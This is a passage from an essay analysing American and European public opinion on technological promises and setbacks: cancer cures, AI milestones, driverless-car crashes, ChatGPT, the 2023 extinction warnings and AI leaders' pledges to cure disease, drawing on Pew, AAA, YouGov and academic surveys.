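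The promised cancer cures also took different paths. Interferon followed the hype cycle most closely, but its largest uses were in other diseases. Gene therapy collapsed twice before it recovered. Watson for Oncology fell from the peak into the trough and stayed there until IBM withdrew it. An investor who bought into each of them at the bottom, assuming that a plateau always follows, would have done well only some of the time.

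### Whether the failures cost medicine public support

Most Americans apparently responded to repeated disappointment by moving the deadline for a cancer cure rather than giving up on one. Gallup's 1949 question asked about the next fifty years, which ended in 1999 without a general cure. That same year, 81% of Americans told Pew Research Center that there would be one by 2050. Comparing expectations now with those in 1949 is difficult because pollsters have asked about deadlines ranging from ten years to a century.

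Pew asked again in 2010 and found that the figure had dropped to 71%. The share who expected astronauts to land on Mars by 2050 also fell over the same period, from 76% to 63%, so endostatin and gene therapy may not be to blame. Americans had become gloomier about the future in general, and the deadline was eleven years closer. In a later Pew survey reported by MedCity News, about seven in ten still expected a cure for most cancers by 2050.

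People are much less hopeful about the near future. Rasmussen Reports' *29% Expect Cure for Cancer in Next 10 Years* found that 29% expected a cure within ten years in 2012, the same share as in 2009, although the share who did not expect one rose six points to 44%. A survey for the American Society of Clinical Oncology, ASCO (2017), found that 79% were at least somewhat optimistic that most cancers would be curable within 50 years, but only 39% thought it would happen within a decade. Most Americans thus seem to discount claims that a cure is imminent without ruling out an eventual one. YouGov found more pessimism when it asked about people's own lifetimes, with 40% calling a cure likely and 46% unlikely.

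Support for cancer research shows no sign of damage. In a March 2016 poll by STAT and the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, nearly half of Americans thought a 20% increase in federal funding was about right, and more than a third wanted a larger one. Two-thirds thought treatment had become more successful. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) found that 74% of voters favoured more federal funding for cancer research in 2015. AACR's *New Survey Finds Overwhelming Public Support for Federal Funding* put the figure at 83% in 2025, with 75% of Republicans and 93% of Democrats in favour. AACR lobbies for such funding, and the government was proposing deep cuts to research at the time of the second survey, which may have rallied supporters. Even so, majorities this large are hard to reconcile with the idea that decades of failed promises turned people against the research.

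In the General Social Survey, which NORC has run since 1972, the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in the people running the scientific community stayed near 40% from the 1970s to 2018. The share for medicine fell from 54% in 1973 to under 40% by 2018. Failed cures could have contributed to that decline, but so could rising medical bills, and confidence in many other American institutions fell over the same decades. If broken promises from researchers were the main cause, confidence in science should have fallen too.

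People might forgive this kind of failure partly because treatment did improve, especially for children with leukaemia, so most families could see some progress. Cancer also remained frightening and common (in AACR's 2015 survey, 88% of Americans knew someone who had had it), and giving up on research would not have made anyone safer. The parents who went back to the polio vaccine after the Cutter incident had been in a similar position.

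That goodwill may not extend to drug companies. AACR (2025) found that 71% of voters had quite a bit or a great deal of confidence in cancer researchers, compared with 60% for researchers in general. But in a survey reported by Science Space Robots' *Study* (2005), 27% of Americans believed that the health industry was hiding an existing cure for cancer. If a company announced a cure, these people might only see it as confirmation that the company could have done so earlier.

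## AI milestones and driverless-car crashes, 1997–2026

AI had several world-famous successes before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, another beat one of the best Go players in 2016, and in 2020 an AI system largely solved a fifty-year-old problem in biology. Pollsters seldom asked about AI in those years, so the effect of these successes on public opinion is mostly unknown. The evidence on driverless cars is much better. AAA, the American motorists' organisation, began polling drivers about them in 2016, two years before one killed a pedestrian.

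### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in New York. Newsweek put the match on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand". There was no regular polling on AI, so American opinion before and after the match can't be compared. As late as 2016, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz) described polls on AI as recent and "not conducted over time".

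Fast and Horvitz studied coverage in the New York Times instead. In the late 1990s, chess became one of the keywords most closely associated with AI, so the match did affect what people read about it. But the share of articles that mentioned AI did not rise sharply until late 2009, twelve years after Kasparov lost.

AlphaGo, a program from Google's London company DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. Go is much harder for computers than chess, and many experts had expected it to be another decade before a program could beat a top player. Go is popular in South Korea, where television channels broadcast the match live.

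Two days after the last game, the South Korean government announced it would spend one trillion won (about $860 million) on AI over five years. The plan included a research institute backed by Samsung, Hyundai and other large companies. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI before it was too late. It was unclear how much of the money was new, but the match at least influenced the timing and was a focusing event for the government, as Sputnik had been in Washington.

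The match's effect on ordinary Koreans is much harder to establish without a poll from before it. Fast and Horvitz cited only a British and an American poll, so their remark doesn't rule out an earlier Korean poll.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. At an international contest in November 2020, its predictions were so accurate that the organisers considered the problem largely solved for single proteins. A protein's shape affects what it does and which drugs can attach to it, so the result was useful to medical researchers. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

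The 2020 announcement came before Pew and Gallup began asking regularly about AI. The Nobel Prize fell between two Pew surveys, in which 51% of respondents were more concerned than excited in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025. The prize had no visible effect, although ten months of other news about AI could have hidden a small one.

AlphaFold is the closest of these feats to a medical cure, but it treated no patients itself. Most people had to take experts' word for its importance, as they did with the mathematical proofs that AI produced in 2026. People who take a drug that chemists designed with AlphaFold's help may never know that it was involved.

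### Hopes and fears in the New York Times

Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three people to read each paragraph, rate how optimistic it was about AI, and mark any of 15 hopes and concerns it contained. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period.

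A growing share of AI articles expressed hope that AI would improve health care. Some described machines that could look after patients, and others described systems that could diagnose them, including IBM's Watson. Fear that humans would lose control of AI also grew, and by the end of the period it was more than three times as common as in the 1980s. Hopes that AI would make work easier became less common, while fears for jobs increased.

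Hope and fear could rise together because both depend on the belief that AI is becoming powerful. In 1988, after the field had failed to deliver on its promises, a common concern was that AI was making too little progress. By 2015, newspaper readers were more likely to encounter both the hope that AI might help doctors and the fear that it might escape control. News of medical progress therefore won't necessarily displace the extinction warning, and could even make it more believable.

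The evidence for this is thin in places. The readers found only 231 mentions of losing control of AI in thirty years, and Fast and Horvitz counted a hope or concern even if only one of the three readers had marked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express the concern. On Reddit, they also found a similar trend in fears of losing control between 2010 and 2015. This makes it less likely that the newspaper's editors alone caused the trend, though Reddit users are not a representative sample of the public either.

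Warnings, as well as achievements, may have increased coverage of AI. The 2009 increase followed advances in machine learning and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, California, where AI researchers discussed whether to limit some research. Horvitz had co-chaired the study behind that meeting. He and Fast say the cause of the increase is unclear.

### The Uber crash of March 2018

AAA asks American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. According to The Enterprise, 75% said yes in 2016. The Christian Science Monitor's *Self-driving cars still seem scary to most Americans* reports that in early 2017, 78% were afraid, 19% would trust the car and 4% were unsure. By December 2017, the share who were afraid had fallen to 63%.

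On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, but investigators found she had been watching a video on her phone. Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars Still Scare a Majority of Americans* reports that in an AAA telephone survey of 1,014 people on 5–8 April, 73% were afraid of self-driving cars, up ten points from December. Among millennials, the share rose from 49% to 64%.

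A ten-point rise is too large to be due to chance, and the interviews took place less than three weeks after Herzberg's death. However, the driver of a Tesla Model X also died in a crash that March (Carrier Management, 2018). Tesla's system only assists a human driver, but many people may not have distinguished it from a driverless car, so the poll may reflect both crashes.

The rise is less impressive in the longer series. Fear was five points lower in April 2018 than in early 2017, before a driverless car had killed anyone. Fear had dropped by 15 points during 2017, with no comparable success to explain it. Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, interprets the drop as growing confidence that the crashes then reversed. But the December 2017 figure could have been unusually low, in which case fear would probably have risen somewhat even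 without the crashes.

Fear stayed high for at least a year. AAA's 2019 telephone survey found that 71% of respondents were afraid of self-driving cars, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey*. Most drivers could avoid the cars without giving anything up, unlike the parents who returned to the polio vaccine within months of the Cutter incident.

### The Cruise accident and AAA's later polls

The table shows AAA's poll results since 2017. The 2020 figures come from AASHTO Journal, the 2021 figures from Albany CEO (2021), the 2022 to 2024 figures mainly from Motor1, and the 2025 figures from Kothari.

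| Poll | Afraid | Would trust it | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | 19% | 4% |
| December 2017 | 63% | – | – |
| April 2018 | 73% | – | – |
| 2019 | 71% | – | – |
| 2020 | – | 12% | 28% |
| 2021 | 54% | 14% | 32% |
| 2022 | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| 2023 | 68% | 9% | 23% |
| January 2024 | 66% | 9% | 25% |
| January 2025 | 61% | 13% | 26% |

The apparent sharp drop in fear between 2019 and 2021 in AAA's polls is probably misleading. The share of respondents who were unsure rose from 4% in 2017 to 28% in 2020, which is hard to explain unless AAA changed how it asked. It polled by telephone in 2018 and 2019 and mostly online by 2024, and people choose "unsure" more readily when they can see it on a screen. Comparing polls from before and after the apparent change is therefore less reliable than comparing polls from the same side of it.

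Fear rose most between 2022 and 2023, by 13 points. Axios (2023) attributes the rise to the spread of assisted driving, in which a human is still supposed to supervise the car, and to well-publicised incidents involving it. No single accident explains the rise, so a series of lesser incidents may have frightened more people than Herzberg's death did.

The most serious accident since then happened on 2 October 2023, seven months after AAA published that result. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with severe injuries. California suspended Cruise's permits, and regulators accused the company of withholding the fact that its car had dragged her.

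AAA's next survey, in January 2024, found no increase in fear of driverless cars, even though a cover-up was among the most damaging news in Slovic's nuclear experiment. Carey, who reported the results for AAA, wrote that fear had not decreased since its spike the year before. The accident may have had little room to raise it further, since only 9% of drivers had trusted the cars beforehand. AAA's question also can't detect whether people who were already afraid became more afraid. The accident still had severe consequences for Cruise, which stopped its driverless service the month it happened. General Motors, Cruise's owner, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

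By January 2025, fear had fallen five points to 61% and trust had risen to 13%. Chance alone could produce a difference of about six points in fear between these two surveys, so the fall may not be real. The rise in trust is slightly larger than chance alone would be likely to produce. *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma) reports that 53% of drivers in the January 2025 survey said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi.

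A separate series of surveys makes a lasting recovery look unlikely. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) analyses yearly surveys of about 2,000 drivers, who first watched a video explaining the levels of automation. Trust in self-driving cars and comfort with robotaxis fell over the six years, but trust in systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision rose. The foundation suggests that news reports of robotaxis passing stopped school buses or driving through police scenes may have raised doubts.

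The foundation also surveyed 316 drivers at both the start and the end of the period. Of those who had originally preferred a car that could drive itself anywhere, 57% later chose less automation, and almost half of those who had wanted no automation later chose some. People at either end of a scale can move in only one direction, so inconsistent answers alone would produce some of this apparent convergence toward the middle.

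Gallup found that people can expect a technology to spread without viewing it more favorably. James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* reports that the share of Americans who expected driverless cars to be common within five years rose from 19% in 2018 to 31% in October 2025. Over the same period, the share who thought roads would be safest with all or mostly driverless cars fell from 28% to 19%. The share who said they would own or lease one was 19% in both years.

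### People who have ridden in a robotaxi

By 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo was providing nearly half a million paid rides a week, according to InsideEVs. But in a February 2026 Pew survey, only 5% of Americans said they had ridden in a driverless car, and 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable doing so (Bishop 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*).

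People who had ridden in a driverless car were far more positive. Bishop found that 40% of them would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports a similar gap from a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026. Of those who had ridden in a driverless car, 72% would be at least somewhat comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of those who had not.

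People who like the idea of driverless cars are more likely to book one, so a link between riding and approval doesn't show that a ride changes people's minds. Batur and Pendyala found that 12.8% of adults aged 25 to 44 had ridden in one, compared with 1.1% of those 65 and older. Men were more than twice as likely as women to have ridden in one, and people with high incomes or graduate degrees were also over-represented among riders. These groups are generally more comfortable with the technology anyway.

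Self-selection could account for the whole gap in comfort between riders and other adults if people who were already comfortable with driverless cars were about eight times as likely to try one. About 7% of adults in this survey had ridden in a driverless car. If 72% of them were comfortable, along with 21% of the other 93%, then about 25% of all adults were comfortable. On those figures, about a fifth of comfortable adults had taken a ride, compared with about 2.6% of uncomfortable adults. That difference is plausible for a new service that operates in only a few cities and that nobody has to use.

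Comparing cities avoids part of this problem. In a survey by the market research company JD Power, 34% of people who lived in cities with robotaxis but had never ridden in one were confident in the technology, compared with 20% of people in the general population without robotaxi experience. InsideEVs reports that about 30% of parents in Waymo's service areas would let their children ride in a robotaxi, compared with 12% of parents in cities without Waymo. Seeing the cars every day may reassure people, but companies choose where to launch, and residents of San Francisco and Phoenix may have been more open to robotaxis before they arrived.

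Having driverless taxis nearby does not guarantee acceptance either. Waymo operates in Los Angeles County, but researchers at the University of Southern California found in spring 2026 that only 5% of residents had recently used a driverless taxi service and that most still doubted such services were safe (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026).

AAA's yearlong trial of a self-driving shuttle came closer to measuring the effect of a ride itself. The Enterprise quotes early results in which positive sentiment increased by 30% after people rode the shuttle. But the passengers had chosen to board, and AAA was running the shuttle partly to win people over. A stronger test would offer free rides to a randomly chosen half of a group and later survey everyone, including those who turned the offer down.

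### Comfort, approval and the wish for control

Even if riding in a driverless car makes people more comfortable, it may not change what they want from government. Batur and Pendyala found that people who had ridden in one were about three times as likely as others to trust AI-powered transport and to support public investment in it. But both groups were equally likely to want communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport and to want a way to take control of the car. About three-quarters of all adults held each view.

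Willingness to use a product can also rise while its reputation declines. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that more Americans were considering Waymo in 2026 even as the public's impression of the company worsened. People may use a service because it is convenient, without deciding that it is good for society. They might likewise take a medicine that AI helped to discover without deciding that AI is good for society.

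Crashes seem to affect fear more than AI milestones affect approval, but the comparison is uneven because pollsters had regularly measured opinion before the crashes and not before the milestones. The Uber and Tesla deaths probably raised fear by several points for a year or more. But most drivers were already afraid before anyone died, and a better safety record might not reassure them all. Hi-Tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* describes a March 2026 survey in which 53% were unwilling to use a robotaxi and another 26% would not consider it. When asked to imagine that the cars were completely safe, 42% were still unwilling and another 22% still would not consider it.

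## ChatGPT and the first extinction warnings, 2022–2024

Hardly anyone could try Deep Blue, AlphaGo or AlphaFold for themselves. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released for free on 30 November 2022, would write an essay or a computer program for anyone with an internet connection. Millions of people tried it within days, and hundreds of millions have used it since. Americans became much more worried about AI in the eight months after its release. The opposite might have been expected, because people who have ridden in robotaxis are more comfortable with them than people who have not.

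### One jump and then a plateau

Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the full series and the interview dates, as reported in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

| Interviews | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
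|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Only the first of these surveys took place before ChatGPT was released. Pew began the second 12 days after the release, so the 2022 figure is not a true baseline, although people often use it as one. The timing probably makes little difference, because concern was within a point of its 2021 level. The release apparently caused no immediate alarm. Many respondents may not have heard of ChatGPT yet, since Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 119* (2023) reports that only 26% had heard a lot about AI of any kind. Nobody seems to have published a survey that was already under way when ChatGPT was released on 30 November.

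Concern then rose by 14 points in under eight months. Pew questioned more than 11,000 people each time, so chance could explain little more than one point of the rise. The share answering "equally both" fell by ten points and the share answering "more excited" fell by five, which suggests that most of the change came from people in the middle. During those months, OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI, and the first widely reported extinction warnings appeared. Pew did not repeat the question in between, so it is impossible to tell how much each event contributed.

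The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI also rose, to 33%. But Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) shows that greater awareness does not by itself explain the jump in concern. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% to 47% among people who had heard a lot, and from 39% to 58% among those who had heard a little. People who had heard a lot were less worried in both surveys. If each group had kept its December views and only the sizes of the groups had changed, overall concern would have fallen by about a point, so what people heard, or what they made of it, must have changed as well.

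Americans still leaned toward a favorable view of medical AI just after they had become more worried about AI in general. In the same summer survey, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 132* (2023), 37% said AI was doing more to help than hurt doctors in providing quality care, 20% said the opposite and 42% were not sure. On keeping personal information private, 10% thought AI mostly helped and 53% thought it mostly hurt.

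Since August 2023, overall concern has stayed between 50% and 52%, partly because age groups moved in opposite directions. McClain and Park report that between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. These changes are probably too large to be due to chance, even though each age group's sample is much smaller than the full sample.

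Also, by August 2023, nine in ten Americans had heard at least a little about AI, so later news mostly reached people who already had a view. And someone who was mildly concerned in 2023 and is alarmed now would give Pew the same answer both times. The more specific fear of job losses did grow during the plateau, with the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rising by seven points between 2024 and 2026.

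### Whether using ChatGPT made people worry

Use of ChatGPT and concern about AI both rose in 2023, but the growth in use probably did not cause most of the growth in concern. Concern rose by 16 points among adults aged 65 and over and by 13 points among those under 30, even though older Americans were much less likely than younger ones to have tried ChatGPT. If trying it were the main source of worry, concern should have risen most among the young.

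In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Age may account for much of this gap, because 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. The frequent users were also more likely than the general public to oppose a pause in AI development. They seem to have had stronger opinions both for and against AI, perhaps because they had seen what the tools could do.

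*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT that 1.6 million users posted between its release and 1 February 2023. People whose jobs involved programming or mathematics tended to join the discussion early and to be positive, while people whose jobs depended on writing joined later and were more sceptical. The tone was favourable at first and became more critical mainly because these sceptics joined. The early enthusiasts mostly did not change their minds.

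That finding shows that social media can mislead as a measure of opinion, because a change in who is posting can look like people changing their minds. The same effect can't explain Pew's jump, since Pew surveys a cross-section of all adults, whether or not they have anything to say about AI. But Pew's respondents may have included people like the sceptical writers on Twitter, who had given AI little thought until it seemed to threaten their work.

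*The next media-fueled moral technology panic* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Dutch survey that followed the same people through most of 2023. The share who had heard of ChatGPT rose from 56% in January and February to 88% in September and October. Those who knew of it rated its effect on society from 1 (it would make society worse) to 7 (better). Their average rating was 3.58 at the start of the year, fell to 3.32 in March and April, and returned to 3.59 by the autumn.

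The dip came in the weeks when GPT-4 and the call for a pause were in the news. Newcomers may explain some of it, because only people who had heard of ChatGPT could answer, and their share rose from 56% to 73% between the two surveys. But the newcomers would have had to give an average rating of about 2.5 to explain the whole dip. More likely, some people who already knew of ChatGPT thought worse of it for a few months.

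Dubèl and colleagues also compared the answers with 2,056 Dutch news articles. People learned of ChatGPT sooner if their usual newspapers and websites covered it more, but the tone of that coverage had no measurable effect on their opinion of it. The researchers estimated what people had read from their general news habits, so they could have missed a modest effect. Still, the Dutch public did not panic, and its view of ChatGPT had recovered by the summer when American concern about AI reached its new high.

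### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

Unlike Pew's 2022 survey, a Swiss study asked the same questions before and after ChatGPT's release. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,514 adults in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. A polling company filled quotas for age, gender and language region, then weighted the answers by education and political orientation as well. The analysis treats the two surveys as separate samples, so it shows only net change.

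Respondents rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions: identifying fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing job applicants to interview, ending a patient's therapy, and releasing a prisoner. They also chose the best arrangement from four options, ranging from AI deciding alone to humans deciding without AI.

Across the seven decisions, "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% of answers to 30%, and "definitely acceptable" fell from 13% to 10%. In four or five of the seven cases (the paper gives both numbers), average acceptance fell by more than chance would explain. Support for humans deciding alone rose from 18% of answers to 26%. Most people still wanted some combination of human and machine, but that share fell from 72% to 67%, mainly because fewer people were willing to let AI decide and have a human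 check.

French and German speakers at first had similar views on using AI in medical decisions, but their views then diverged. On a five-point scale, French speakers' acceptance of AI diagnosis fell from 2.75 to 2.33, while German speakers' fell from 2.76 to 2.63, a drop that could be due to chance. The share who wanted only humans to decide whether to end a patient's therapy rose from 30% to 56% among French speakers and from 28% to 32% among German speakers.

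There were similar splits by education and gender. People with university degrees hardly changed their view of AI diagnosis, but acceptance fell from 2.68 to 2.40 among those with the least education. Women became significantly less accepting in five of the seven cases, while men did so only for loans.

ChatGPT reached both language regions on the same day, so the release alone can't explain why French speakers reacted so much more strongly. Baumann and colleagues suggest that news media in the two languages presented AI differently, but did not analyse the coverage. Swiss news outlets gave AI far more space during the boom, and the survey cannot separate the effect of the product from the effect of the news coverage.

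The study has other limits as evidence about cause. It included only one survey from before the release, so acceptance could already have been falling. Other events in the almost year and a half between the surveys could also have affected people's views. For example, the collapse of the bank Credit Suisse in March 2023 might have made people warier of any new way of deciding on loans. The researchers asked about ChatGPT only in the second survey, when 96% had heard of it and 45% had tried it. They do not report whether users were more or less accepting than other people.

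The extinction warnings probably don't explain the Swiss results. Respondents first read a definition of AI that covered systems already in use and their obvious successors, with an instruction to disregard "unrealistic" machines that surpass human intelligence, such as Skynet in the Terminator films. Some people may have thought of Skynet anyway, but the study is mainly evidence that trust in ordinary uses of AI fell, including uses that have little to do with chatbots.

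### The warnings of spring 2023

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers soon signed it. In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

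Governments responded quickly. *Big bang, low bar* lists the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament among the places where people discussed existential risk from AI that year. Britain held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. The warnings were a focusing event for political leaders, as Sputnik and AlphaGo had been.

The warnings' effect on public opinion is much harder to determine. The best-known polls on the subject date from April 2023, after the letter but before Hinton's announcement and the one-sentence statement, and no earlier survey had used the same questions. The polls are more useful as evidence of how much people's answers depend on the question.

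YouGov first asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Critics pointed out that the poll had just asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and had mentioned the "profound risks" described in the pause letter, either of which could have made people fearful. So YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 citizens on 7–11 April. It left out the question on intelligence, moved the mention of the pause to the end, listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. Although 10% chose that answer, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, the same 46% total as in the first poll.

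The order of the questions evidently made little difference to that result. But people express concern about many threats when a pollster names them. In the second poll, 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, 53% about a pandemic and 25% about an alien invasion. Earlier in the same poll, before YouGov named any causes, only 43% had been concerned about human extinction in general. It is illogical to worry more about extinction by AI than about extinction from all causes combined, so naming the threat must have raised the figure for AI.

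Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked about the same danger in different ways that month. It surveyed 2,444 people from an online pool and adjusted their answers to represent American adults. The table compares its results with those of YouGov's second poll.

| What the poll asked about extinction caused by AI | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| At least somewhat concerned about it (YouGov) | 46% |
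| At least somewhat likely, with no time limit (YouGov) | 44% |
| At least moderately likely within 50 years (Rethink Priorities) | 22% |
| At least moderately likely within 10 years (Rethink Priorities) | 9% |
| The single most likely cause of human extinction (Rethink Priorities) | 4% |

Some of the gap between the pollsters may come from their different samples, but the last three figures come from the same people. Nearly half of Americans feared extinction by AI, but one in 25 thought it the most likely cause of human extinction (42% chose nuclear war), so advocates and sceptics could both cite accurate figures. Rethink Priorities found that 72% worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects.

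Support for a six-month pause was more robust, though it also varied. In its first poll, YouGov described the letter and its signatories' fears, and found 69% in favour and 13% opposed. In the second, it randomly gave each person one of three wordings. Support was 57% when the question mentioned no arguments, 61% with the original wording, and 60% when the question also quoted critics of the letter. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, but only about 330 people saw each version, so the poll could easily have missed a difference of less than about seven points.

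The larger change was an eight-point fall in support between the two polls, which worded the question identically. People in the second poll answered the pause question after considering nine ways humanity could end, which might have been expected to increase support. Perhaps the letter had less influence after a couple of weeks. Rethink Priorities, whose question mentioned technology leaders on both sides, found 51% in favour and 25% opposed.

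Poll results differed most on AI's overall effects. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities put the figure at 48%. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have brought hostile robots to mind, and 46% of its respondents chose equal amounts of good and harm. Rethink Priorities let people say that AI would do slightly more of one than the other, and only 19% chose the middle option. Differences between the questions probably explain most of the gap, as with the Quinnipiac and Gallup polls of 2026.

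### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Many critics, including the editors of the journal *Nature* in June 2023, objected that talk of extinction would distract the public from harms that AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

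Each participant in the three main groups read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

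The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm also rose slightly, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. By this measure, the headlines did not make people take present harms less seriously.

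One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. But in the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, well within the range of chance. People in every group of that experiment, including those who had just read about catastrophe, thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

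These experiments are good evidence that a person can worry about both. But they measured opinion right after a single reading, and by 2024 many participants had probably already met the extinction warning. Rating scales also let people express concern about everything at once, while parliaments and newspapers have to choose what to focus on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but notes that it does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

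Warnings about extinction may be a weak way to win people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings have not led to sustained public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about nearer harms to jobs, relationships and mental health. They aim to mobilise the public, so they are not neutral, but 2023 polling by Rethink Priorities supports them on one point. It found that people's everyday worry about AI was less closely linked to whether they thought it might cause human extinction than to whether they expected it to do more harm than good.

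## The promise that AI will cure disease, 2024–2026

While Pew's measure of concern about AI stayed near its 2023 level, the heads of the largest AI companies began describing AI's potential benefits to the public in more detail, repeatedly mentioning cancer. Between October 2024 and September 2025, the leaders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each said that AI might cure cancer, though they gave different reasons and deadlines. Many Americans share this hope, but it has not improved their overall view of AI.

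### Who promised what, and by when

The most detailed promise came from Amodei (2024), who predicted in his October essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, counted from the arrival of "powerful AI". He defined this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. He thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

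Counting from the earliest date, the results would arrive between 2031 and 2036. Amodei's list included preventing Alzheimer's disease, doubling the human lifespan and eliminating most cancer, with cases and deaths both falling by 95% or more. He expected some rare cancers to persist, and wrote that the list would almost certainly be wrong in its details.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said on the television programme 60 Minutes in 2025 that he believed the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence*. VentureBeat quotes him more tentatively, as saying "I think one day maybe we can cure all disease". He said that designing a drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. But the usual ten-year figure includes trials in patients. If trials take six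 of those years, a company that designs its drug in a month still needs more than six years.

Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a Google spin-off that uses AI to find drugs. As of February 2026, the company had not yet tested its cancer drugs in people but hoped to start clinical trials by the end of the year, according to Fortune (2026).

Altman was vaguer in *Abundant Intelligence*, a blog post of 23 September 2025. He wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, AI might work out how to cure cancer or how to give every student on earth a personal tutor, and that nobody would want to choose between the two. He gave no date and did not explain how computing power would lead to a cure. He was mainly arguing for building more data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, and offered the cure as one reason to do so. He wanted OpenAI to be able to produce a gigawatt of new AI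 infrastructure every week.

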